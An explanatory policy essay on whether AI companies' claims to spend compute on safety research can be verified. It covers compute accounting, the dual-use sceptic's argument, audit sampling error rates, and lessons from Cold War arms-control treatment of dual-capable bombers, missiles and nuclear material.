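# Verifying Whether AI Training Compute Is Used for Safety

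## What it means to check the purpose of computing power

Purpose verification means checking what computing power is used for. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use large stocks of specialised chips. The same chips can train a more capable model this month and run experiments next month on keeping such models under human control. Such equipment is dual-capable, meaning that it can serve either of two purposes without any visible change, like an aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. So when a company or a government claims that some share of its computing power goes to safety, inspecting the hardware will not show whether the claim is true.

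Checking the purpose of computing power is part of the wider field of AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025), defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Its examples for AI include the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and the size of a developer's computing resources.

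### Chips, operations and hours

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for the computing power used in AI work. Much of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Operators install thousands of them in data centres and connect them into clusters that work as one system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why policymakers have taken a particular interest in compute. Chips are physical objects, a few firms dominate their production, and a large cluster draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice it, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to restrict.

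Compute is commonly measured in two units, FLOP and GPU-hours. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, so a total in FLOP measures the work done. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, regardless of how much work it does.

An example shows how GPU-hours relate to FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, puts the full speed of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, one GPU-hour yields at most about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer that keeps 10,000 of these chips busy for 90 days uses 21.6 million GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the same GPU-hours yield about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

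The difference can matter in law. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶. The run in the example exceeds the European threshold at either speed, but the American one only at the higher speed.

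Chips do two main kinds of AI work. Training changes a model's internal parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a company may run many copies of the model at once to produce a great many answers. A workload is one identifiable job on a set of chips, with its own code, data and outputs. Purpose is easiest to discuss for individual workloads, because a data centre may serve a dozen purposes in a day.

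### Amount, operation, purpose

A verifier can ask how much compute a developer has or has used, what kind of operation the chips perform (mainly whether they are training or running models), and what the work is for. These questions generally get harder to answer in that order.

How far down the list a verifier must go depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that checking a cap on the number of chips a company may own requires no knowledge of how anyone uses the chips, only assurance that there are no large hidden clusters. Checking a ban on large training runs also requires information about the operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator might demonstrate compliance by keeping a register of its chips' activities, letting the verifier test the register, and then showing that the chip-hours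 still unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. For a pledge to use some share of compute for safety, the verifier must check the purpose itself, because that is all the pledge specifies.

Suppose a developer reports two workloads that each further trained the same model on 1,000 chips for ten days, or 240,000 GPU-hours. One rewarded the model for refusing to help design a pathogen, and the other rewarded it for writing faster software. A ledger that recorded only the amount of compute and the type of operation would show two identical entries. To tell the workloads apart, a verifier would have to look at the training data, the scoring rule, and perhaps what the staff did with the resulting model.

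The tools available soonest can measure how much compute is used but show little about what it is used for. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, parties can verify the amount of compute and its division between training and inference today or in the near future. The board also warns that meters added to existing hardware, which record energy use and communication between chips, cannot verify internal information about the computation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that knowing a model's total training FLOP, or the ratio of training to inference, provides little information about compliance with more specific rules, so a verification system needs evidence about each workload that no different workload could match.

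Even with a complete record of a workload, someone must still judge whether it counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative policy proposals from August 2026, predicts that regulators will find safety research very difficult to distinguish from capabilities research. Companies know more about their own work than any regulator does, and most research will probably be a mixture of the two. Verifying purpose therefore requires establishing what ran and then applying some standard to those facts. Baker and colleagues deal almost entirely with the first step. They consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, and they treat writing good rules as a separate unsolved problem. How much of their toolkit applies to purpose depends on whether anyone can define "safety" in terms of such properties.

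Both company promises and policy proposals now depend on being able to check what computing power is used for. Companies have promised compute to safety work, and Baker and colleagues mention that leading developers have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for steering the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own.

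Proposals followed within weeks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggested that "pacing" should mean moving compute and talent out of the riskiest automated research once that research crosses a risk threshold. The freed resources would go to serving customers and building applications, or to research on safety and societal resilience. The AI Futures Project would set minimum shares of compute for safety work and for external inference (running models for outside customers). Under either proposal, a company could keep all its chips and run them around the clock, so a verifier who could only count chips could not tell whether the company had complied.

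### Who checks whom

The public depends almost entirely on what a company chooses to publish. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post from IFP, complains that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside companies and that public disclosure about how they develop AI is minimal. Outside readers cannot demand the underlying records, and unless a law makes the company's statement binding, a company that misreports risks mainly its reputation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. This warning is apt for claims about purpose, since outsiders have so little to compare them with.

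A regulator is in a stronger position with a company on its own territory, because it can compel answers and punish false ones. IFP thinks that the threat of legal action alone may make domestic enforcement feasible today, without any new technology. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though auditors with the access of privileged employees would be better. Such access would settle most questions of fact, but the company would still have more expertise than the regulator, which is why the same proposal expects trouble over what counts as safety.

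An auditor's assignment matters as much as its access. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December 2026 the companies behind the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. The auditor is to monitor model safety, which concerns how models behave, and it could do that fully without learning what share of a company's chips was used for safety research.

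Rival states have no shared court and don't presume each other's good faith. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with a government's resources that is actively trying to defeat the checks, and the LessWrong post assumes two such opponents, each with the best offensive hacking skills in the world. The inspected party also has legitimate reasons for secrecy, because data centres hold trade secrets and sometimes military ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even basic facts about location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. Verification between states therefore has to produce a trustworthy answer while revealing very little else.

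Technology might one day check how computing power is used. IFP lists candidates such as metering devices in data centres, security features inside chips and the automatic re-running of small samples of work, but says that none is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on the problem. If governments wanted a reliable agreement now, IFP expects that they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Scher and Thiergart are a little more hopeful, and argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But access is what rivals are least willing to give, so a method that works for a regulator may be useless between states. A claim that verification is possible or impossible therefore means little unless it specifies who is checking whom.

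### Declarations, errors and confidence

Checks of this kind usually begin with the operator declaring its uses of compute to the verifier. Any use it does not report is undeclared. Baker and colleagues adapt a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, and divide the verifier's job in two. The verifier must establish that the declared uses are what the operator claims and comply with the rules. It must also establish that the operator has not left out any uses, whether in data centres the verifier knows about or in ones it does not. A party intent on cheating would exploit whichever check is weakest, so checking declared workloads thoroughly gains little if large undeclared ones go unnoticed.

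If a company promises a share of its compute to safety, somebody has to check its total compute use as well as the purpose of the safety work. A company that declares 100 million GPU-hours, 25 million of them for safety, reports a share of 25%. If it actually used 130 million, the true share is about 19%, even if every declared safety workload is genuine. Checking the purpose of the safety work would not reveal the shortfall.

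A verifier can miss a violation, or raise a false alarm by finding a compliant party in breach. Making a test more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 workloads break the rules, and a test catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of compliant workloads. It would flag nine violations and about 50 compliant workloads, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

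An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further. Odd results can have innocent explanations, so Baker and colleagues set out a series of escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier may first ask for clarification, then concentrate its effort on the suspect site, then seek more intrusive access than usual. In extreme cases, it may demand that the operator shut down some or all of its clusters during the inquiry, at a high economic cost. Each step requires some cooperation. A regulator can order a company to hand over its logs, but a rival government may treat such a request as a provocation.

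Small violations may also be hard to detect. Many methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, and Baker and colleagues note that these may not reliably distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. This is one reason they limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months. Promises about safety can depend on differences that are small in proportion but large in absolute terms. At a company with 100,000 chips, two percentage points of a year's compute is about 17.5 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as the entire 90-day training run in the earlier example. A measurement with an error of a few per cent could miss a difference of that size.

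For these reasons, verification can increase confidence that a party is complying but cannot prove it. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as tools that give one party "greater confidence" that the other is following the rules, and Baker and colleagues give a 90% probability of compliance as an example of what a verifier might conclude. Whether 90% is enough depends on the stakes. An investor reading a company's annual report might accept much less. A government that has held back its most advanced AI projects in return for a rival's promise would probably want much more. However, the risk of detection also deters violations, so a party with much to lose may comply even if it is far from certain to be caught.

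## The argument that dual use defeats verification

Export-control rules apply the term "dual-use" to goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military applications. Some authorities stretch it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* cites a US regulation on pathogen research that covers any work with possible effects on public health, farming, the environment or national security. Sceptics about purpose verification stretch the term again, to chips that serve both safety research and capabilities research. In full, their argument has five premises:

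1. The same chips do safety work and capabilities work.
2. An outsider who observes the chips in operation cannot tell which of the two they are doing.
3. Even someone who reads the code and the data cannot reliably draw the line.
4. The access needed to try would expose secrets that the parties will not give up.
5. Even if a verifier classifies today's compute correctly, the operator can switch it to other work tomorrow, or match it with hidden compute.

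The conclusion is that nobody can verify what compute is for.

Few people would dispute that safety and capabilities work share chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the almost $9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, which gives outsiders reason to ask what the money was used for.

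### What each premise rules out

Safety training can use the same chips as other training, but this defeats only one verification method, hardware inspection. An inspector who has counted the chips can still ask for the logs. The argument's other premises rule out further methods.

| Premises granted | What fails | What a verifier could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chips (1) | Counting and inspecting hardware | Measuring the chips in operation, reading records, questioning staff |
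| Shared chips, indistinct signals (1, 2) | Satellites, power meters and other outside measurements | Reading code, data and logs |
| The same, and code that does not settle the matter (1, 2, 3) | Classifying a workload from its contents | Evidence about plans, people and the later use of results, or a rule that avoids the distinction |
| Shared chips, indistinct signals, secrecy (1, 2, 4) | Checks between parties that refuse access | A regulator with legal powers, an auditor sworn to secrecy, or a proof that reveals little |
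| Switching and hidden compute (5) | Claims about a company's total compute or its future conduct | Confirming what a declared workload did |

Another weakness of outside measurement is that the most conspicuous workloads are a small part of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. A verifier who recognised all of these runs from outside would still have to explain 77% to 90% of R&D compute spending, depending on the developer.

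Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for some verifiers than for others. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it allocates compute and says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. A rival government could hardly expect the same access.

The premises also differ in how much they can prove alone. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives auditors of company disclosures much the same two tasks that Baker and colleagues set for international agreements: checking the declared uses and ruling out hidden ones. Verification needs at least one working method for each task, so a sceptic only has to show that every method fails for one of them. Hidden compute alone could therefore defeat a claim about the share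 of compute used for safety.

Hidden compute has little to do with dual use, however. A secret cluster would break a cap on chip numbers even if every chip could do only one job. Switching does depend on dual use, and how much it matters depends on how soon the switched chips would produce a significant result. Nuclear inspectors can estimate the equivalent interval from a state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which favours verification, concedes that there is no comparably mature science of predicting improvements in AI.

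The premise about code and the premise about secrecy are also in some tension. If nobody could tell whether compute was used for safety even after reading the code and data, a company that refused to show them would be withholding little that could help a verifier. A sceptic can fall back on secrecy if the premise about code fails, but can't treat the two premises as strengthening each other.

Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that dual use defeats verification. An engineer might testify that her "safety" project existed to speed up the next product, and this would be good evidence of its purpose even if no inspector had read the code. The sceptic must also argue that testimony, internal plans and a model's later history are worthless or unavailable.

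### Computation, intention or outcome

The premise about code is hard to assess without a definition of "purpose". Suppose a safety team trains a model to find mistakes in its own software, so that the model will report them to a human supervisor. A product team runs the same script on the same data because customers will pay for software with fewer bugs. Each run uses 500 GPUs for four days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. The code is identical, so a verifier could not tell the two runs apart by reading it.

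One possible answer is that a run's purpose is determined by its computation. The two runs then have the same purpose, whatever the teams think, and a verifier with access to the code and data could classify them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes close to this position. It counts compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Both runs would probably count as capabilities compute, regardless of the safety team's intentions.

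If purpose depends on intention, the runs differ in purpose, and the verifier needs evidence of what people intended. Project plans written before the run, interviews with staff and a record of who commissioned the work would help. The log that Dean and Larsen propose includes an owner for every R&D workload, but a label that is so easy to write is weak evidence by itself. Intentions can also be mixed, since the safety team may know that its results will please the product team and be glad of it.

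A run's purpose could instead depend on what happens to the model it produces. The product team's run and the safety team's run would then be indistinguishable on the day they finish. They would differ only once the product team releases its model to customers and the safety team keeps its own in the laboratory.

The timing problem is worse in a second case. In March, a safety team spends 2 million GPU-hours training a model to spot errors in other models' reasoning, and the company reports this as safety compute. In September, the product team uses that model to score answers during training of the next commercial release.

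If the computation itself determines a run's purpose, the September training does not change how the March run should be classified. A cautious verifier would have asked in March whether such a model could improve a product, and might have counted the run as capabilities compute from the start. If the company's intention determines the purpose, the March report was honest and remains correct, and only the September training is capabilities compute, even though the company gained a better product from work it reported as safety.

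If the outcome decides the classification, the company must correct its March figures. Suppose it reported 100 million GPU-hours for that quarter, 4 million of them for safety. Moving the 2 million out of safety cuts the safety share from 4% to 2%, months after the public read the first number. A verifier could enforce such corrections by keeping a register of finished models and checking which later workloads load them. Dean and Larsen propose a similar test for customer traffic, in which companies would report separately any external inference that feeds back into capabilities, for example because the company trains on the outputs. Reused files leave traces that a verifier can check, but an idea that a researcher picked up in March and applied in September may leave none.

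The premise about code is true if purpose means intention or outcome, since code alone can't establish either. It is much weaker if purpose means the likely effect of the computation, although experts may still disagree about that effect. Whoever writes the rule therefore has some control over whether the premise holds. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect metric, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work go uncounted.

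A verifier who applies a deliberately broad definition of capabilities compute can establish that at least a certain amount of research compute went to work that was unlikely to do much for capabilities. This does not reveal the company's aims, which are presumably what it was talking about when it promised to work on safety. A sceptic may therefore object that the method changes the subject, and would be partly right. The minimum may be enough for a policy meant to slow capabilities research. It is less satisfactory for a safety pledge, because compute that does nothing for capabilities may do nothing for safety either.

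### The category-error objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the US-based National Institute for Public Policy, attack the whole project. Their subject is agreements between the United States and China rather than companies' safety pledges, but much of the argument carries over. Arms control, as they describe it, works by counting weapons and capping the number. To apply this "count-and-cap" logic to AI is a category error, in their view, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. The same model might do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help to design proteins in a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (The authors disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which came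 out of a conversation with one of them.)

They also make a political argument that doesn't depend on the technology. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American institutions make American companies comply. They argue that past treaties taught violators about the other side's weapons. A government that cannot trace chips has little hope of establishing what they are used for. As evidence that even hardware is hard to police, they cite the prosecution of three men in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

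Dodge and Hochberg are right about inventories, but a purpose check doesn't have to rely on counting chips. The three jobs that left the inventory unchanged would leave very different entries in a log of requests and answers. The check would still depend on whether a verifier may see that log and whether it is honest and complete, but the general-purpose nature of the technology doesn't determine either.

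Dual use may even help the verifier. AI Frontiers points out that AI chips are general-purpose computers, so engineers can run sophisticated verification mechanisms on the chips themselves. Inspectors can't do this with uranium. Part of this advantage still lies in the future. Writing before most of the current proposals, the Centre for Future Generations noted that remotely checking a chip's location, user and exact use would require mechanisms that existing chips lacked.

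Feasibility studies are also more hopeful than the category-error objection suggests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still found that many international agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances. It concluded that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, that effort would include building and installing narrow-purpose verification hardware. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that an adversary will never make that effort in good faith. The finding does not refute this, because it is conditional on the effort. It also does not show that anyone could tell safety research from capabilities research, which is harder than checking many other rules on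 development.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls a total ban on military AI unworkable, but argues that states could prohibit some applications if they clearly defined the banned uses and could verify compliance. The objection that AI is general-purpose is strongest against rules that cover AI as a whole, because a rule about one kind of workload gives the verifier something more definite to look for.

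### Judgement at the end of every instrument

Another objection is that verification depends on human judgment, however good the instruments are. If a meter records an unexpected surge in power, someone must decide whether it reflects a fault or a secret project. An auditor must decide whether a workload is safety research, and a minister who reads the auditor's report must decide whether a breach is serious enough to act on. People making these decisions under pressure may see what they hope to see, and the party under suspicion can contest every step.

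Supporters of slowing AI development concede part of this argument. The AI Futures Project describes a scheme that would let companies advance capabilities when they had a strong case that doing so was safe. It says the scheme would be ideal if implemented well, but is less robust to malice or incompetence in government because risk assessment is subjective.

The Cold War offers a precedent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections had value because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not results from seismology. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty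 signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley fears a vicious circle in AI verification. A party worried about spying restricts the monitors' access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Monitors then need more intrusive access to meet that standard, which renews the worry about spying. At any point, an opponent can present a hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

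This is a serious political difficulty, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible. Tax inspections, financial audits and nuclear inspections also end with a human judgement, and few people conclude that tax returns can't be verified. Some judgements are also easier to dispute than others. Two honest engineers will rarely disagree about whether a cluster was running in May, but they may well disagree about whether a study of a model's reasoning was safety research.

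Rule-writers can reduce the second kind of dispute by settling some questions in advance. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, even when they disagree about how much an activity helps capabilities. Daley recommends that the parties test proposed methods together before their negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions about the cheater, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. He expects these measures only to slow the circle.

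### Impossible, or possible with a known error

Several of the sceptics' premises describe verification as difficult, but their conclusion treats it as impossible. The premise about code rules out only reliable judgement, and unreliable judgement still has some value, depending on its error rate.

Dean and Larsen, for example, suggest that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. Suppose 10% of the compute in that class really went to capabilities research. If readers recognised every misclassified project, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If they recognised only half, it would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A second sample of the same size would raise that to about 95%, if the misreporting continued and the readers' mistakes were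 independent. The check is much weaker against small violations. If only 2% of the compute were misclassified, and readers again missed half of the misclassified projects, one sample would expose the misreporting about 26% of the time.

The sceptic's best answer is that an error rate is known only for the kind of opponent the testers tried, which is why Daley puts so much weight on agreeing in advance what kind of cheater to test against. A test on honest but muddled projects might show that readers recognise half of the misclassified ones, but they could recognise far fewer if a company wrote its descriptions to mislead. Readers' mistakes might also not be independent, since a description that fools one reader may fool them all.

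Dean and Larsen do not think their baseline method would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate and would need testing against people trying to beat the audit.

If a margin of error of six percentage points held, its usefulness would depend on the claim being verified. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown in which capabilities R&D falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. An error of six points could not hide a failure to make a cut that large. In one of their example disclosures, though, R&D with minimal effect on capabilities takes only 4% of the company's compute. With the same margin of error, an auditor could confirm a deep cut in capabilities research but not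 whether safety researchers had received half the compute the company promised them.

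## How arms control dealt with dual-capable aircraft

American and Soviet negotiators faced the problem of dual use long before AI chips existed, because several of their treaties had to deal with dual-capable bombers. Most of their rules concerned how an aircraft was equipped and how many warheads it should count as carrying. They seldom tried to establish what the other side intended to do with it.

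### What outsiders can see of a bomber

*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why it can be unclear whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional. Some systems can carry either kind of warhead, while others come in separate nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. All American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear mission can also carry conventional weapons.

Satellites can photograph an aircraft but not the inside of its closed bomb bay, and a warhead's radiation is too weak to detect from far away. Much of the equipment that makes an aircraft nuclear-capable, such as wiring and connectors, is also small and internal. Analysts therefore have to infer the payload from indirect evidence, and they have mistaken conventional payloads for nuclear ones and nuclear payloads for conventional ones.

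Acton gives several examples of weapons whose nuclear capability was misdescribed or misjudged. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany, and official press releases called them "atomic-capable". Some B-29s could carry atomic bombs, but these had not been modified to do so. In 1962 American intelligence spotted Soviet coastal-defence cruise missiles in Cuba and judged them to be conventional, although the Soviet Union had shipped nuclear warheads for them. In 2017 North Korea described an exercise by American B-1B bombers as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", but the B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and the United States had since modified the aircraft so that they could not carry nuclear weapons.

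Acton thinks that such mistakes could lead to nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reply that no dual-capable system has ever caused nuclear escalation. They disagree about the consequences of ambiguity, which leaves open what an inspector could do to reduce it. The B-1B case suggests that the answer depends on which country is looking, since Russia had a treaty right to inspect converted American bombers and North Korea did not.

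### Differences that a satellite could see

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, was to limit each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, and later to 2,250. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, lists the aircraft types that counted as heavy bombers. But the Soviet Union used 31 aircraft of one listed type, the Myasishchev, as tankers to refuel other planes.

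The negotiators presumed that every aircraft of a listed type was a heavy bomber. An aircraft could be left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these features by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote intelligence. A painted stripe would not qualify because it has no bearing on what the aircraft can do, and removing wires inside the fuselage would not qualify because satellites could not detect the change.

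The presumption put the burden of proof on the owner. The Soviet Union agreed to make its 31 tankers suitably different from bombers within six months of the treaty entering into force, and the United States did not have to show that anyone planned to use them as bombers.

The rule had exceptions. The Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, closely resembled the Tupolev-95 bomber, but the parties agreed to treat it as a different type in its current configuration, and added that this set no precedent. They also relaxed the test for telling existing bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not, accepting any externally observable difference, whether or not it affected the aircraft's function. The United States gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs a distinctive curved fairing where the wing meets the body. Such a mark identifies declared aircraft in satellite images, but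 it would not stop a dishonest owner from hanging missiles on an unmarked one.

Neither state ratified SALT II, though both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research organisation. The six-month deadline for the tankers therefore never took legal effect.

### Counting rules and converted bombers

The START treaty of 1991 added inspections on the ground. The articles in the US State Department's *START Treaty* required bombers of the same type to be distinguishable if they belonged to different categories, such as those equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, for other nuclear weapons, or only for conventional weapons. The treaty's definitions, in an excerpt from the Federation of American Scientists, base the categories on the armament bombers are equipped for "or on their purpose". Purpose mattered for test and training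 aircraft, but even training bombers had to look different from bombers in other categories.

Nobody could see how many weapons a bomber would carry in a war, so the parties agreed on how many warheads each type of bomber would count as. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one. A hundred American cruise-missile bombers therefore counted as 1,000 warheads, although a B-52H can carry up to 20 of the missiles.

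The timing rules were also cautious. A bomber newly equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles moved into the more heavily counted category as soon as it left the workshop. A bomber converted into a "former heavy bomber" changed category only when inspectors had finished their visit or the 20 days allowed for it had run out. The Federation of American Scientists also lists a legally binding letter on the B-1 among START's associated documents, with detailed provisions to give confidence that the aircraft was not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

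New START, in force from February 2011, simplified the count. The treaty text, published by NTI as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limits each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. For missiles, the parties counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles, each of which holds one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Every deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation acknowledged that satellites could track the number of Russian bombers but not the number of warheads at their bases. It was somewhat reassured that 15 years of START inspections had taught American officials a good deal about what the aircraft could carry.

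Under New START, a heavy bomber's location was also evidence of its role, because neither party could base nuclear and conventional heavy bombers at the same air base unless both agreed. When a party converted the first bomber of a type, it had to show the result to the other party at an exhibition. Inspectors could then confirm later conversions and revisit formerly declared sites to check that nobody was using them for purposes inconsistent with the treaty.

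To convert the B-1B, technicians welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for the cruise-missile pylons so that the pylons no longer fitted, according to the US Air Force's fact sheet. They also removed the connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) counts 41 B-52H conversions between September 2015 and March 2017. Thirty of those aircraft are in the active fleet, ten are in storage, and the air force lost one in an accident.

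On 5 February 2018, the day the numerical limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it could not confirm that the converted bombers were incapable of using nuclear weapons. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bay, which the inspectors had no way to test. Inspectors could see that the Americans had followed the agreed procedure, but they could not tell whether the result was irreversible.

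The conversions were easy to reverse. The air force estimated that restoring about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 per aircraft, and an official in the B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy". A former B-52 pilot described the conversions as a hedge against an uncertain future.

The restraint therefore depended on the treaty staying in force. The parties extended New START by five years on 3 February 2021, and the treaty allowed no second extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A US law of December 2024 allows the air force to make the converted B-52s nuclear-capable again. Just before the treaty expired, Scappatura and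 Tanter calculated that doing so would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s in the active fleet from 46 to 76, and their maximum load from 920 cruise missiles to 1,520. The present stock of those missiles is only about 500, so the number of aircraft would not be the immediate limit.

### The fighters left out

SALT and START covered heavy bombers, which START defined mainly by a range of more than 8,000 kilometres. Several European members of NATO fly much smaller aircraft that can drop American B61 nuclear bombs as well as conventional ones. These have included the F-16, the Tornado and, more recently, the F-35A. No nuclear arms treaty has limited them. During the SALT talks, Soviet negotiators pressed to count American nuclear-capable aircraft based in and around Europe, but the United States refused. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped combat aircraft, including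 these fighters, but had no rule about which of them could carry nuclear bombs.

Without such a rule, the owners do not have to keep the two roles apart. Acton reports that the United States does not group its dual-use aircraft by function, either by location or within its military organisation, and that Russia seems to group few if any of its own. He therefore proposes modest steps. Governments would declare which types are nuclear, conventional or dual-use, and privately discuss any observable differences between versions.

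Fighters would have been harder to regulate than bombers. They are more numerous, and conventional missions are a large part of their work, so a permanent conversion would burden their owners more. Bomber conversion was therefore a relatively favourable case, and its history does not prove that verifiers can handle dual-capable equipment in general.

### Missiles, plutonium and toxic chemicals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 posed a different problem because it banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked the same from outside. Help Net Security describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons outside the canister, which differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Inspectors did not need to open the missile or learn how its warheads worked. They also did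 not need to know what the Soviet Union wanted the missile for, since the ban applied to the type of missile.

Uranium and plutonium raise the question of use more directly, because they can fuel either a power station or a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND working paper's lead author, describes the accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts with measurements and surveillance.

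The aim of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement is timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

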